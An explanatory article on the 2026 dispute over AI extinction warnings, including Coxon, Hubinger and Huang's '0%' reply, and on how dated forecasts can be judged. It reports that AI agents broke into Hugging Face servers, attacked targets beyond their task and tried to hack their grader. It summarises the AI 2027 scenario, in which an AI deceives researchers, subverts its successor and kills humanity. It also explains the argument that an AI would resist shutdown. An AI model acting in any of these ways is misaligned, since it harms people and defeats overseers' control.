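# Industry leaders' replies to AI doom forecasts, and how predictions dated to 2030 can be judged

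## The September 2026 dispute and the terms it uses

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 20 September, CBS broadcast an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the AI industry. Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

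Coxon's warning is a doom forecast, meaning a statement that AI will or may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He gave it a deadline, and Huang replied with a year and a number. Judging the exchange will still take more than waiting for those dates to pass, partly because "could" is a weaker word than "will" and partly because of how forecasts work.

### From the resignation to the interview

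OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a rival of Anthropic, had published several blog posts expressing concern over the weekend before Coxon's first post. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, the journalist Casey Newton (2026) recounts that he was about to send out a column on OpenAI's posts when Coxon's appeared. Coxon's post drew 159 million views within days. Coxon was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. He said he was optimistic about coordination between them, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what the models can do.

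Current Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon the same day, and Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, counted several current and former employees among those giving warnings. In the best-known reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that the warning was also supported by researchers at OpenAI and by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

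Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was the first prominent official to reject the warning. At a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September, he called this kind of thinking a "doom loop". A Chinese-language account, 财联社's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), reports his remarks more fully. He said that people were afraid of data centres and of change, and that one well-written tweet had combined all those fears. Michael thought that free markets, cooperation across the industry and talks with government could reduce the harms Coxon described.

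Michael was also in a dispute with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. The company had wanted to bar the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Michael helped lead the negotiations, which collapsed, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but a second case was still before an appeals court in Washington, and Michael insisted in the same appearance that the label stood. Meanwhile, members of Congress were pressing for strict rules on extinction risk, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

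The argument reached the heads of the companies on Saturday 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a smaller AI company. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

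Amodei's plan has three steps and does not call for a halt. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees. Next, companies in democracies would adopt common safety standards and limits on speed. The last step would be to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said he had thought little of calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argued that current models can teach them more, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

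Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in a post that weekend. He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and he asked the government to help with international coordination. Altman had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also called for a slowdown.

President Trump rejected the executives' appeals. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after they were made, he told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. On Monday 14 September he wrote in a series of social media posts that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was pleasing only China. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that he revoked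 his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight on returning to office in 2025, and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Shares slipped that Monday morning because a slower build-out would mean fewer orders for chips and building materials.

Reactions to the refusal did not divide neatly along party lines, because voters' dislike of new data centres had already made AI a problem for the administration before the November midterm elections. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic congressman and White House chief of staff, read Amodei's essay as an admission that the industry did not know where it was heading, and accused Trump of nodding off. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Congress was too divided to act and that China was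 pursuing its own form of AI governance, and judged major new rules unlikely before a serious incident. Trump held that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar", but he named nobody for the post and set no date for either.

Huang's remark was circulating by then, a day before the broadcast. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted it with his advice a few weeks earlier that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control. The two positions are compatible, since a person can favour caution and still think it impossible that the world will end by 2030. In the interview, Huang accepted that concerns about safety were legitimate but rejected the prediction of doom as irresponsible and unscientific.

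### Why anyone thinks AI could cause extinction

The usual argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, perhaps faster than people can inspect the results. The argument also depends on the system having a goal that nobody intended. This could happen because developers adjust a modern model in training until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and a model can score well for reasons they would not like. Developers can treat this as a fault to repair in a weak system, but a superintelligent one would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. People might be unable to stop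 it, and would then have lost control. Extinction could follow if the system treated humans as an obstacle or used up what they need to live.

The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) pairs such loss-of-control scenarios with another kind, in which a rogue state or criminal group uses AI as a weapon, for instance to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. The replies to Coxon dealt mainly with loss of control. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but fears the superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce. His forecast is about machines that do not yet exist, so the behaviour of today's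 models is only indirect evidence for or against it.

### What a forecast commits its maker to

People on both sides of the September dispute used "doomsday", "the end of the world" and "kill us all" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter when checking a prediction. Extinction means the death of every human being. A catastrophe kills a large stated share of humanity, such as a tenth (more than 800 million people), but not everyone. A catastrophe of that size would be far worse than any war in history, but it would not fulfill a prediction of extinction. A hijacked internet could do great damage without being either.

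A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a percentage. A dated prediction states or clearly implies a deadline for the event. Hubinger's statement is both, although "more than 10%" is a range and his decade runs to 2036. Coxon gave a date but no probability. Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, that define what would make a prediction true, the deadline, and who decides. None of the September statements included resolution criteria.

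Suppose a weather forecaster in Chicago gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. The resolution criteria might be that the official reading from the gauge at O'Hare airport shows at least a hundredth of an inch of rain from one midnight to the next. If the gauge stays dry, the forecaster was not wrong, since she had called a dry day nine times as likely as a wet one. But the result doesn't show that 10% was the right figure, because a dry day fits 5% or 20% nearly as well.

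Judging her accuracy takes a long series of forecasts. If she gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and her figures are good, it should rain on about ten of them. If it rains on forty, she has been putting the chance much too low. If it rains on none, she has almost certainly been putting it too high. Assuming that one day's weather does not affect the next, the probability of a hundred dry days in a row at a true 10% is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. A short run is much weaker evidence, because ten dry days in a row would happen about 35% of the time even if every forecast were exactly right.

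If a colleague of hers says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0%, rain tomorrow would prove him wrong. A dry day would slightly favour his forecast over hers, since he gave it a 100% chance and she gave it 90%, but it wouldn't show that rain was impossible. His claim is bolder than hers, and in an ordinary dispute about the weather, people would soon find out if he were wrong.

The same logic applies to extinction forecasts, but there are few ways to check them. The years to 2030 happen only once, so we can't count how often extinction occurs across a hundred comparable decades. If people are still alive in 2031, that result, like the dry day, will be what Huang expected and also what anyone who put the risk at 10% thought more likely. If humanity is extinct by then, Huang will have been wrong, but nobody will be left to record it.

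A fair observer has no stake in the answer and holds Coxon and Huang to the same rules. Such an observer could wait until 2030 and still learn little about who was right from the date alone. Some related claims can be checked much sooner. Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, a period that ends in September 2027.

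## What the warnings claim, and by what date

Amodei's deadline is the nearest of several. By the autumn of 2026, the warnings in circulation ranged from a hijacked internet within months to everyone dying, with no date given. The man who gave the most famous warning was not making a forecast himself.

### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon's best-known sentence, about the end of the decade, describes what the developers of AI "earnestly believe". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, along with replies from staff at several AI companies. Because the sentence is about what people believe, it is already true or false, and a confidential survey of those companies could test it before 2030.

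Coxon shares the fear, since he accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". But his "could" does not imply any particular probability. Researchers who put the risk at 1% and at 60% can both say that AI could kill everyone.

The day after resigning, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that current AI is no threat to civilisation, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). He was frightened by how fast it was improving itself. His warning therefore depends on recursive self-improvement going much further within a few years.

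Other researchers backed the claim about extinction more clearly than the date. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Neither mentioned the end of the decade. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to get past all the ways AI could go badly at the current pace. These posts are decent evidence that fear of extinction is common inside the companies, though staff who thought Coxon was wrong may have kept quiet. They are weak evidence that people there expect extinction by 2030.

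Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade", by contrast, was his own forecast. In the same post he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He gave an outcome, a deadline and a minimum probability, which is more than anyone else in the dispute offered. He gave no maximum, so his actual estimate could have been 15% or 70%.

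Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He added that nobody really knows how to estimate it, although he thought it would be silly to say 1%. He gave no deadline for the 10%, but said he used to think such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or even less.

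A month later, Hinton told the *Guardian* that the chance was 10% to 20% over the coming decades, as 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a range of 10% to 50% that Hinton had given at another time. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. As a comparison, he said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. Someone who uses a number this way is mainly saying that the risk is too large to ignore, and it would be a little unfair to grade him as if he had measured it.

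Amodei warned about what machines will be able to do. He wrote that a stronger successor to the swarm that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His period of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027. If it passes without a takeover, Amodei may still have been right about the capability, because developers might have contained such a swarm or prevented one from forming.

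Amodei also worried that the damage would keep growing afterwards if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He did not attach that condition to the first 6 to 12 months. Nothing in the passage is about extinction, and in January Amodei (2026) had called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Christiano, the former government safety official, gave the vaguest deadline. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neither phrase contains a number or a year. His claim is also broader than Coxon's, because people could permanently lose control of AI and survive.

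### Where the year 2030 comes from

Coxon gave the date as "the end of the decade" without naming 2030. That means 31 December 2029 if the decade began in 2020, and 31 December 2030 if it began in 2021. Most people who use the phrase probably mean "around 2030". Huang turned it into a calendar year when he gave a 0% chance that 2030 would be the end of the world. Taken literally, his words do not rule out extinction in 2028, though he surely meant to rule that out too.

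The phrase is also easy to confuse with "within a decade", an error of about six years. In September 2026, the end of the decade was about three or four years away, while the end of Hubinger's decade was ten years away.

There is one widely read account that does put human extinction in 2030, and it is a story.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The paper describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might reach superintelligence by using its AI systems to speed up its own research. In its scenario, China steals one of the company's models in early 2027, which leaves OpenBrain only months ahead. By March OpenBrain has a model that programs better than the best humans, and it runs 200,000 copies at once. By September a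 successor, Agent-4, is better than people at AI research. Researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. The news leaks in October, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee presses on because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The successor wins the government's trust during 2028 and gains increasing influence. It then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two AIs build a joint system that both countries accept as the guarantor of a peace treaty. Robot factories spread over the following years. In mid-2030 the joint system finds that people are in its way. It releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, then triggers them,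 and drones kill the survivors.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers shut it down after catching it deceiving them. OpenBrain starts again from older models and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. It still reaches superintelligence in 2028. Humanity survives, but a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first. They say they were not aiming at any particular outcome, and they added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same beginning. They did not publish a probability for either. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median date for the explosive phase of AI progress had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, though 2027 remained his single most likely year. The others had medians later in the 2020s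 or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which would mean about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast.

The path to mid-2030 requires that pace, a bad decision by the committee, and then an AI that chooses to kill people, so its chance must be lower than one in five. The scenario also has two endings, so it is unfair to describe it as a prediction that AI will kill everyone in 2030. The dates of some earlier milestones have since passed, and those milestones can be used to test the scenario's accuracy.

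### The Yale poll of chief executives

Business leaders had given dates even earlier. In June 2023 a Yale University summit polled 119 chief executives, including the heads of large retail and drinks companies. Egan (2023) reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years*, that 8% of them said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said it could do so in ten. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried.

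Five years from the poll is June 2028 and ten years is June 2033, so only the 8% who chose five years picked a date before 2030. The headline figure of 42% combines the five-year and ten-year groups. It is the share of executives who thought destruction possible within ten years, not the probability of destruction, and some of them may have thought it very unlikely. The three groups add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for an executive who thought it might take thirty years. Because few of these executives built AI, the poll is better evidence of how far the worry had spread by 2023 than of how large the risk was.

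### Warnings without a date

Some of the bleakest forecasts have no deadline. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, every human being will die. This forecast is conditional. They treat the outcome as close to certain once somebody meets the condition, and argue that it is much easier to foresee than the timing. They want governments to stop anyone from building such a system. If governments did so, nobody could check the forecast because its condition would never be met.

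Kokotajlo's scenario is full of dates, but he also has an undated estimate. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%. That figure covers every year in which it might happen, and Kokotajlo has not said that there is an 80% chance of extinction in 2030, when it happens in the scenario's race ending. Christiano once tied his estimate to an event instead of a year, giving even odds of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level.

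In 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including Amodei and Altman, signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no date or probability, which probably made it easier for so many people to agree on it.

The largest samples of expert opinion come from surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2024 they questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more. Seventy-two percent said AI safety research should have a higher priority.

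The outcome in that question is wider than extinction. A world in which everyone is alive but has permanently lost any say over the future would count, so the result does not show that half of these researchers give extinction itself a 10% chance. The number is also sensitive to wording. In the previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues put three versions to different groups among 2,778 researchers:

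- One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, with no time limit. The median answer was 5%.
- Another gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The median answer was 10%.
- A third group answered the first question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median was again 5%.

The 10% looks odd beside the first 5%, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end so badly, and it cannot be more probable than all of them together. The more specific wording probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid danger to mind. The average answers were higher than the medians, at roughly 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very large figures. The only time limit in the three versions is a century, so these surveys don't show what researchers think about 2030.

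The Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, found no widely accepted estimate of how soon an AI catastrophe might happen. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which the AP cited and which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control of AI as "unusually ambiguous". It found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

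### The warnings side by side

In the table, "own forecast" means the speakers gave their own view of what may happen, and "scenario" means a story about how it might happen.

| Speaker | Outcome | Date | Probability | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | Extinction | End of the decade | None ("could") | Report of others' beliefs |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | September 2036 | More than 10% | Own forecast |
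| Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction | None for the 10%; the danger may be ten years away or less | About 10% | Own forecast, very rough |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Extinction | The coming decades | 10% to 20% | Own estimate, though he denies predicting |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | None ("could") | Conditional forecast, assuming a stronger swarm that is just as badly aligned |
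| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" | Own forecast |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, April 2025 | Extinction | Mid-2030 | None for the ending; about one in five for the pace | Scenario |
| Chief executives at Yale, June 2023 | Destruction of humanity | June 2028 (8% of them) or June 2033 (34%) | None ("could") | Poll of own opinions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Extinction | None | Near certainty | Conditional forecast, assuming someone builds superintelligence with current methods |
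| Kokotajlo | Extinction | None | About 80% | Own forecast |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | At least 10%, according to over half | Survey of own forecasts |

Only Hubinger's row has extinction, a definite year and a probability together, and his year is not 2030.

### How the headlines changed the claims

News reports changed most of the claims. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon. The summary points under it keep the two men's claims separate, but many people read only headlines. The combined forecast is a good deal stronger than Hubinger's. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the ten years to September 2036 would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9^0.43,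 since 4.3 of the ten years would have passed). Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, so he might well put more of the risk in the later years, which would make the 2030 figure lower still.

Better-resourced newsrooms also mixed up the speakers. In a longer copy of its story that ABC News ran, the Associated Press reported that Coxon had estimated a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. The probability and period match those in Hubinger's post. 凤凰网科技 also attributed the estimate to Coxon in its report on Hinton's interview. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) put Hinton's name above the question of whether AI could kill humans within a decade, and directly below it described the Anthropic researcher's warning as covering ten years.

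Other outlets turned Coxon's report of what AI developers believe into a claim of his own. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) did this and left the date out of its headline. The headline on Welch's article kept the date but also attributed the warning to Coxon. The summary line of Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) narrowed the danger to the technologies that Anthropic was racing to build, although Coxon had written about everyone building AI. TMZ wrote that he believed AI could kill everyone "without regulation", a condition absent from the sentence in his post. Zeteo announced nine experts warning that AI could kill us all "very soon", but its list included Wang, who gave no date, and Wolfe, who had no probability for extinction to give.

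Amodei's range shrank in the same way. The summary line of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) kept only the near end, "as soon as six months from now". The Associated Press kept both ends but wrote that the takeover might be possible in that time unless companies put more effort into safeguards. It thus applied to the first year a condition that Amodei had attached to the later damage. This matters for anyone checking his forecast in September 2027, because on the Associated Press's version an uneventful year might mean only that the safeguards worked.

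The word "could" mostly remained throughout. Even Chen's headline, which uses "kills" rather than "could kill", puts 10% before the verb. The change from "could" to "will" is easier to find in the replies. Huang's "0% chance" does contradict Hubinger, who thinks the risk is real and substantial, but as an answer about the world ending in 2030, it sounds like a reply to someone who had said the world would end.

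## What industry leaders have said in reply

A critic of a doom forecast can reject its date, its probability or its possibility. A critic who rejects the date says that AI will not kill everyone by 2030, which leaves open whether it will by 2045. One who rejects the probability accepts that it could happen but puts the chance at, say, one in a million, whereas Hubinger puts it above one in ten. One who rejects the possibility says that it can never happen. This is by far the boldest position, because it requires being right about every AI system that people will ever build. Huang has at times taken each of these positions. Most of the other chief executives have been more careful.

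### Huang, from "I'm not sure" to "0%"

In December 2025 the podcast host Joe Rogan asked Huang about Elon Musk's view that AI has an 80% chance of going well and a 20% chance of getting people into trouble. Rogan compared this to firing a ten-shot revolver with two bullets left. Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025), which includes a translated transcript, reports that Huang said he was not sure what lay ahead and doubted that anyone knew. TechSpot describes Musk's 20% as the chance that AI could destroy humanity, and reports that Huang declined to give a direct answer. Rogan had asked only about "trouble", so even a direct answer might have revealed little about Huang's view of extinction.

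Huang was firmer when Rogan raised the fear that people would lose control and no longer be the dominant species. "I just think it's not going to happen," he said, and then, "I just think it's extremely unlikely." TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan* quotes both sentences under a headline that doomsday is "never" going to happen. The second is weaker, since something extremely unlikely can still happen.

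He gave Rogan several reasons for his optimism. *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) quotes him as saying that progress moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead". He argued that no single system can break away from the rest because all the main developers advance at about the same pace. He said powerful AIs would watch each other, much as computer security teams share news of attacks and fixes. He also said that developers were spending most of AI's added computing power on making models check their own answers.

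A bolder claim appeared in the same month in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025), which introduces Stephen Witt's biography of Huang and reports Witt's finding that Huang sees "zero risk in developing superintelligence". If that is accurate, Huang was indefinitely ruling out danger from a technology that does not exist yet.

Huang sounded more generous in January 2026 on the podcast *No Priors*. He said that the "battle of the narratives" between optimists and pessimists had been one of his main impressions of 2025, and that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side, according to TechSpot. He also granted that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by doomers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. But he argued that when 90% of the messages are about the end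 of the world, people are too scared to make the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He thought that "God AI", a single system with supreme command of human language, genomes, proteins and physics, might arrive on "biblical" or "galactic" timescales, but he knew of no company that believed it was close and no researcher with a reasonable ability to build it.

By the summer Huang was answering critics regularly. In June, in an interview that Fortune (2026) carried, he said that society needed "new social norms" and urged everybody to use AI. In July he spoke to the news site Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*) at the opening of a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron makes AI systems for Nvidia. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and said the same of the idea that it would destroy half of American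 jobs. If the second remark was aimed at Amodei, it misstated his forecast. Amodei had said in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs within five years, which is far fewer jobs.

According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang also asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not materialised. Waiting for a danger to materialise is sensible when the harm comes in small amounts, but it cannot work for extinction, because nobody would survive to write the rules.

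On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump phoned him. Trump told the crowd that robots would not take over and called the controversy a hoax, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *AI poses ‘zero' pc risk of world’s end by 2030* (2026). Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026) presented the two men as increasingly united against AI doomerism.

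Reporters disagreed about how far Huang agreed with Trump. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*, he agrees that the doomsayers are perpetrating a hoax. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, also reported that he agreed, but Dina, writing for the same site four days later, said that Huang had not adopted the word "hoax" and had only called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Huang also credited an Anthropic whistleblower, presumably Coxon, with courage and said that the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. At the summit he also advised companies to pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina's headline dates that advice to August,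 but Huang gave it less than a week before CBS broadcast his interview.

Later that week, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Huang opposed new laws specific to AI and said that safety was an engineering responsibility for each company. He then gave CBS his "0% chance" forecast. In the same interview, Hong reports, he said that companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification, and that compromising safety "can't happen". He also said the industry should go as fast as it can "but not faster than we should". Amodei could agree with that last phrase, but the two men differ over who decides what is too fast. Huang would leave the decision to each company under existing law, while Amodei wants outside evaluators and common limits.

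Huang's "extremely unlikely" and "0%" are compatible if the first covers all of the future and the second only the next four years, since a shorter period should carry a smaller risk. His doubt that anyone knows where AI is heading is harder to reconcile with his calling one possible outcome complete nonsense. He may have become more certain between December and July. But in the statements that these outlets report, he does not cite any discovery that would explain the change, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the meantime.

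### LeCun, Andreessen and the other chief executives

Yann LeCun has the strongest scientific credentials of anyone who rejects the warnings. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and both of them are now deeply worried. LeCun used to be chief AI scientist at Meta and has since started AMI Labs. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, he said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026). The phrase "zero concerns" in the headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, comes from his remarks about the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, which he called "totally preventable".

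Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known earlier rebuttal. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, meaning that it treats a machine as something that can have wishes. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asked what observation could prove the worriers wrong. He did accept that AI would make it easier for bad people to do bad things. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

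Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, nine years before Huang used the same adjective. His position had shifted by July 2025, when he wrote in a letter about Meta's plans for superintelligence that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. On 16 September 2026 the Taiwanese site NOWnews (2026), in *AI末日警報響不停！*, grouped him with Altman as two executives hurrying to calm the public with the message that "we" would do the right thing. That message concerns the companies' intentions, and a person could believe it and still think that well-meaning companies might lose control of what they build.

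Altman has both warned and reassured people about AI for more than a decade. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post of June 2025, he predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, although he expected the decade to be very different from any before it. He therefore expects people to be alive after 2030. Newspapers quoted both his warnings and his reassurances in September 2026. The two don't contradict each other, because someone can think that things will probably go well and still find the remaining risk intolerable.

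In remarks reported by IANS, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that AI should help humanity and remain under human control. He also joined the calls for a "deliberate" pace, which puts him closer to Amodei than to Huang. He did not mention extinction in those remarks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the large AI companies, has no product to defend in this dispute. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus, who had watched him on CNN, wrote a post that began by defending him. Marcus wrote that people had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He considered Coxon a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, and thought Hubinger's post corroborated him, but saw no reason to think that they understood the world outside their field. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all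 humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm, that many of its risks are real and that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030.

| Reply | What it denies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, December 2025: "extremely unlikely" | Any large probability of losing control | A small chance, at some unknown date |
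| Huang, July 2026: "complete nonsense" | The possibility, if he meant it literally | Nothing |
| Huang, September 2026: "0% chance" | The date, and any probability of extinction by then | Everything after 2030; he also calls safety concerns legitimate |
| LeCun, October 2026: not worried "at all" | The probability, at any date | Serious failures of design and oversight |
| Andreessen, June 2023: "category error" | The possibility that AI would decide to kill people | People using AI to do harm |
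| Zuckerberg, September 2026 | None of them | The size of the risk |
| Altman, 2015 to 2026 | None of them, though he expects people to be alive in the 2030s | A risk serious enough to need international coordination |
| Nadella, September 2026 | None of them | The size of the risk |
| Marcus, September 2026 | The date; he also doubts that there is any route to extinction | Serious harms, and superintelligence eventually |

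Huang's "0%" covers only the years through 2030, so he and Hubinger, who says "more than 10%", could both be right if nearly all the risk Hubinger forecasts falls between January 2031 and September 2036. To reject Hubinger's forecast outright, a critic needs an argument that also holds for those later years.

### Safety as an engineering problem

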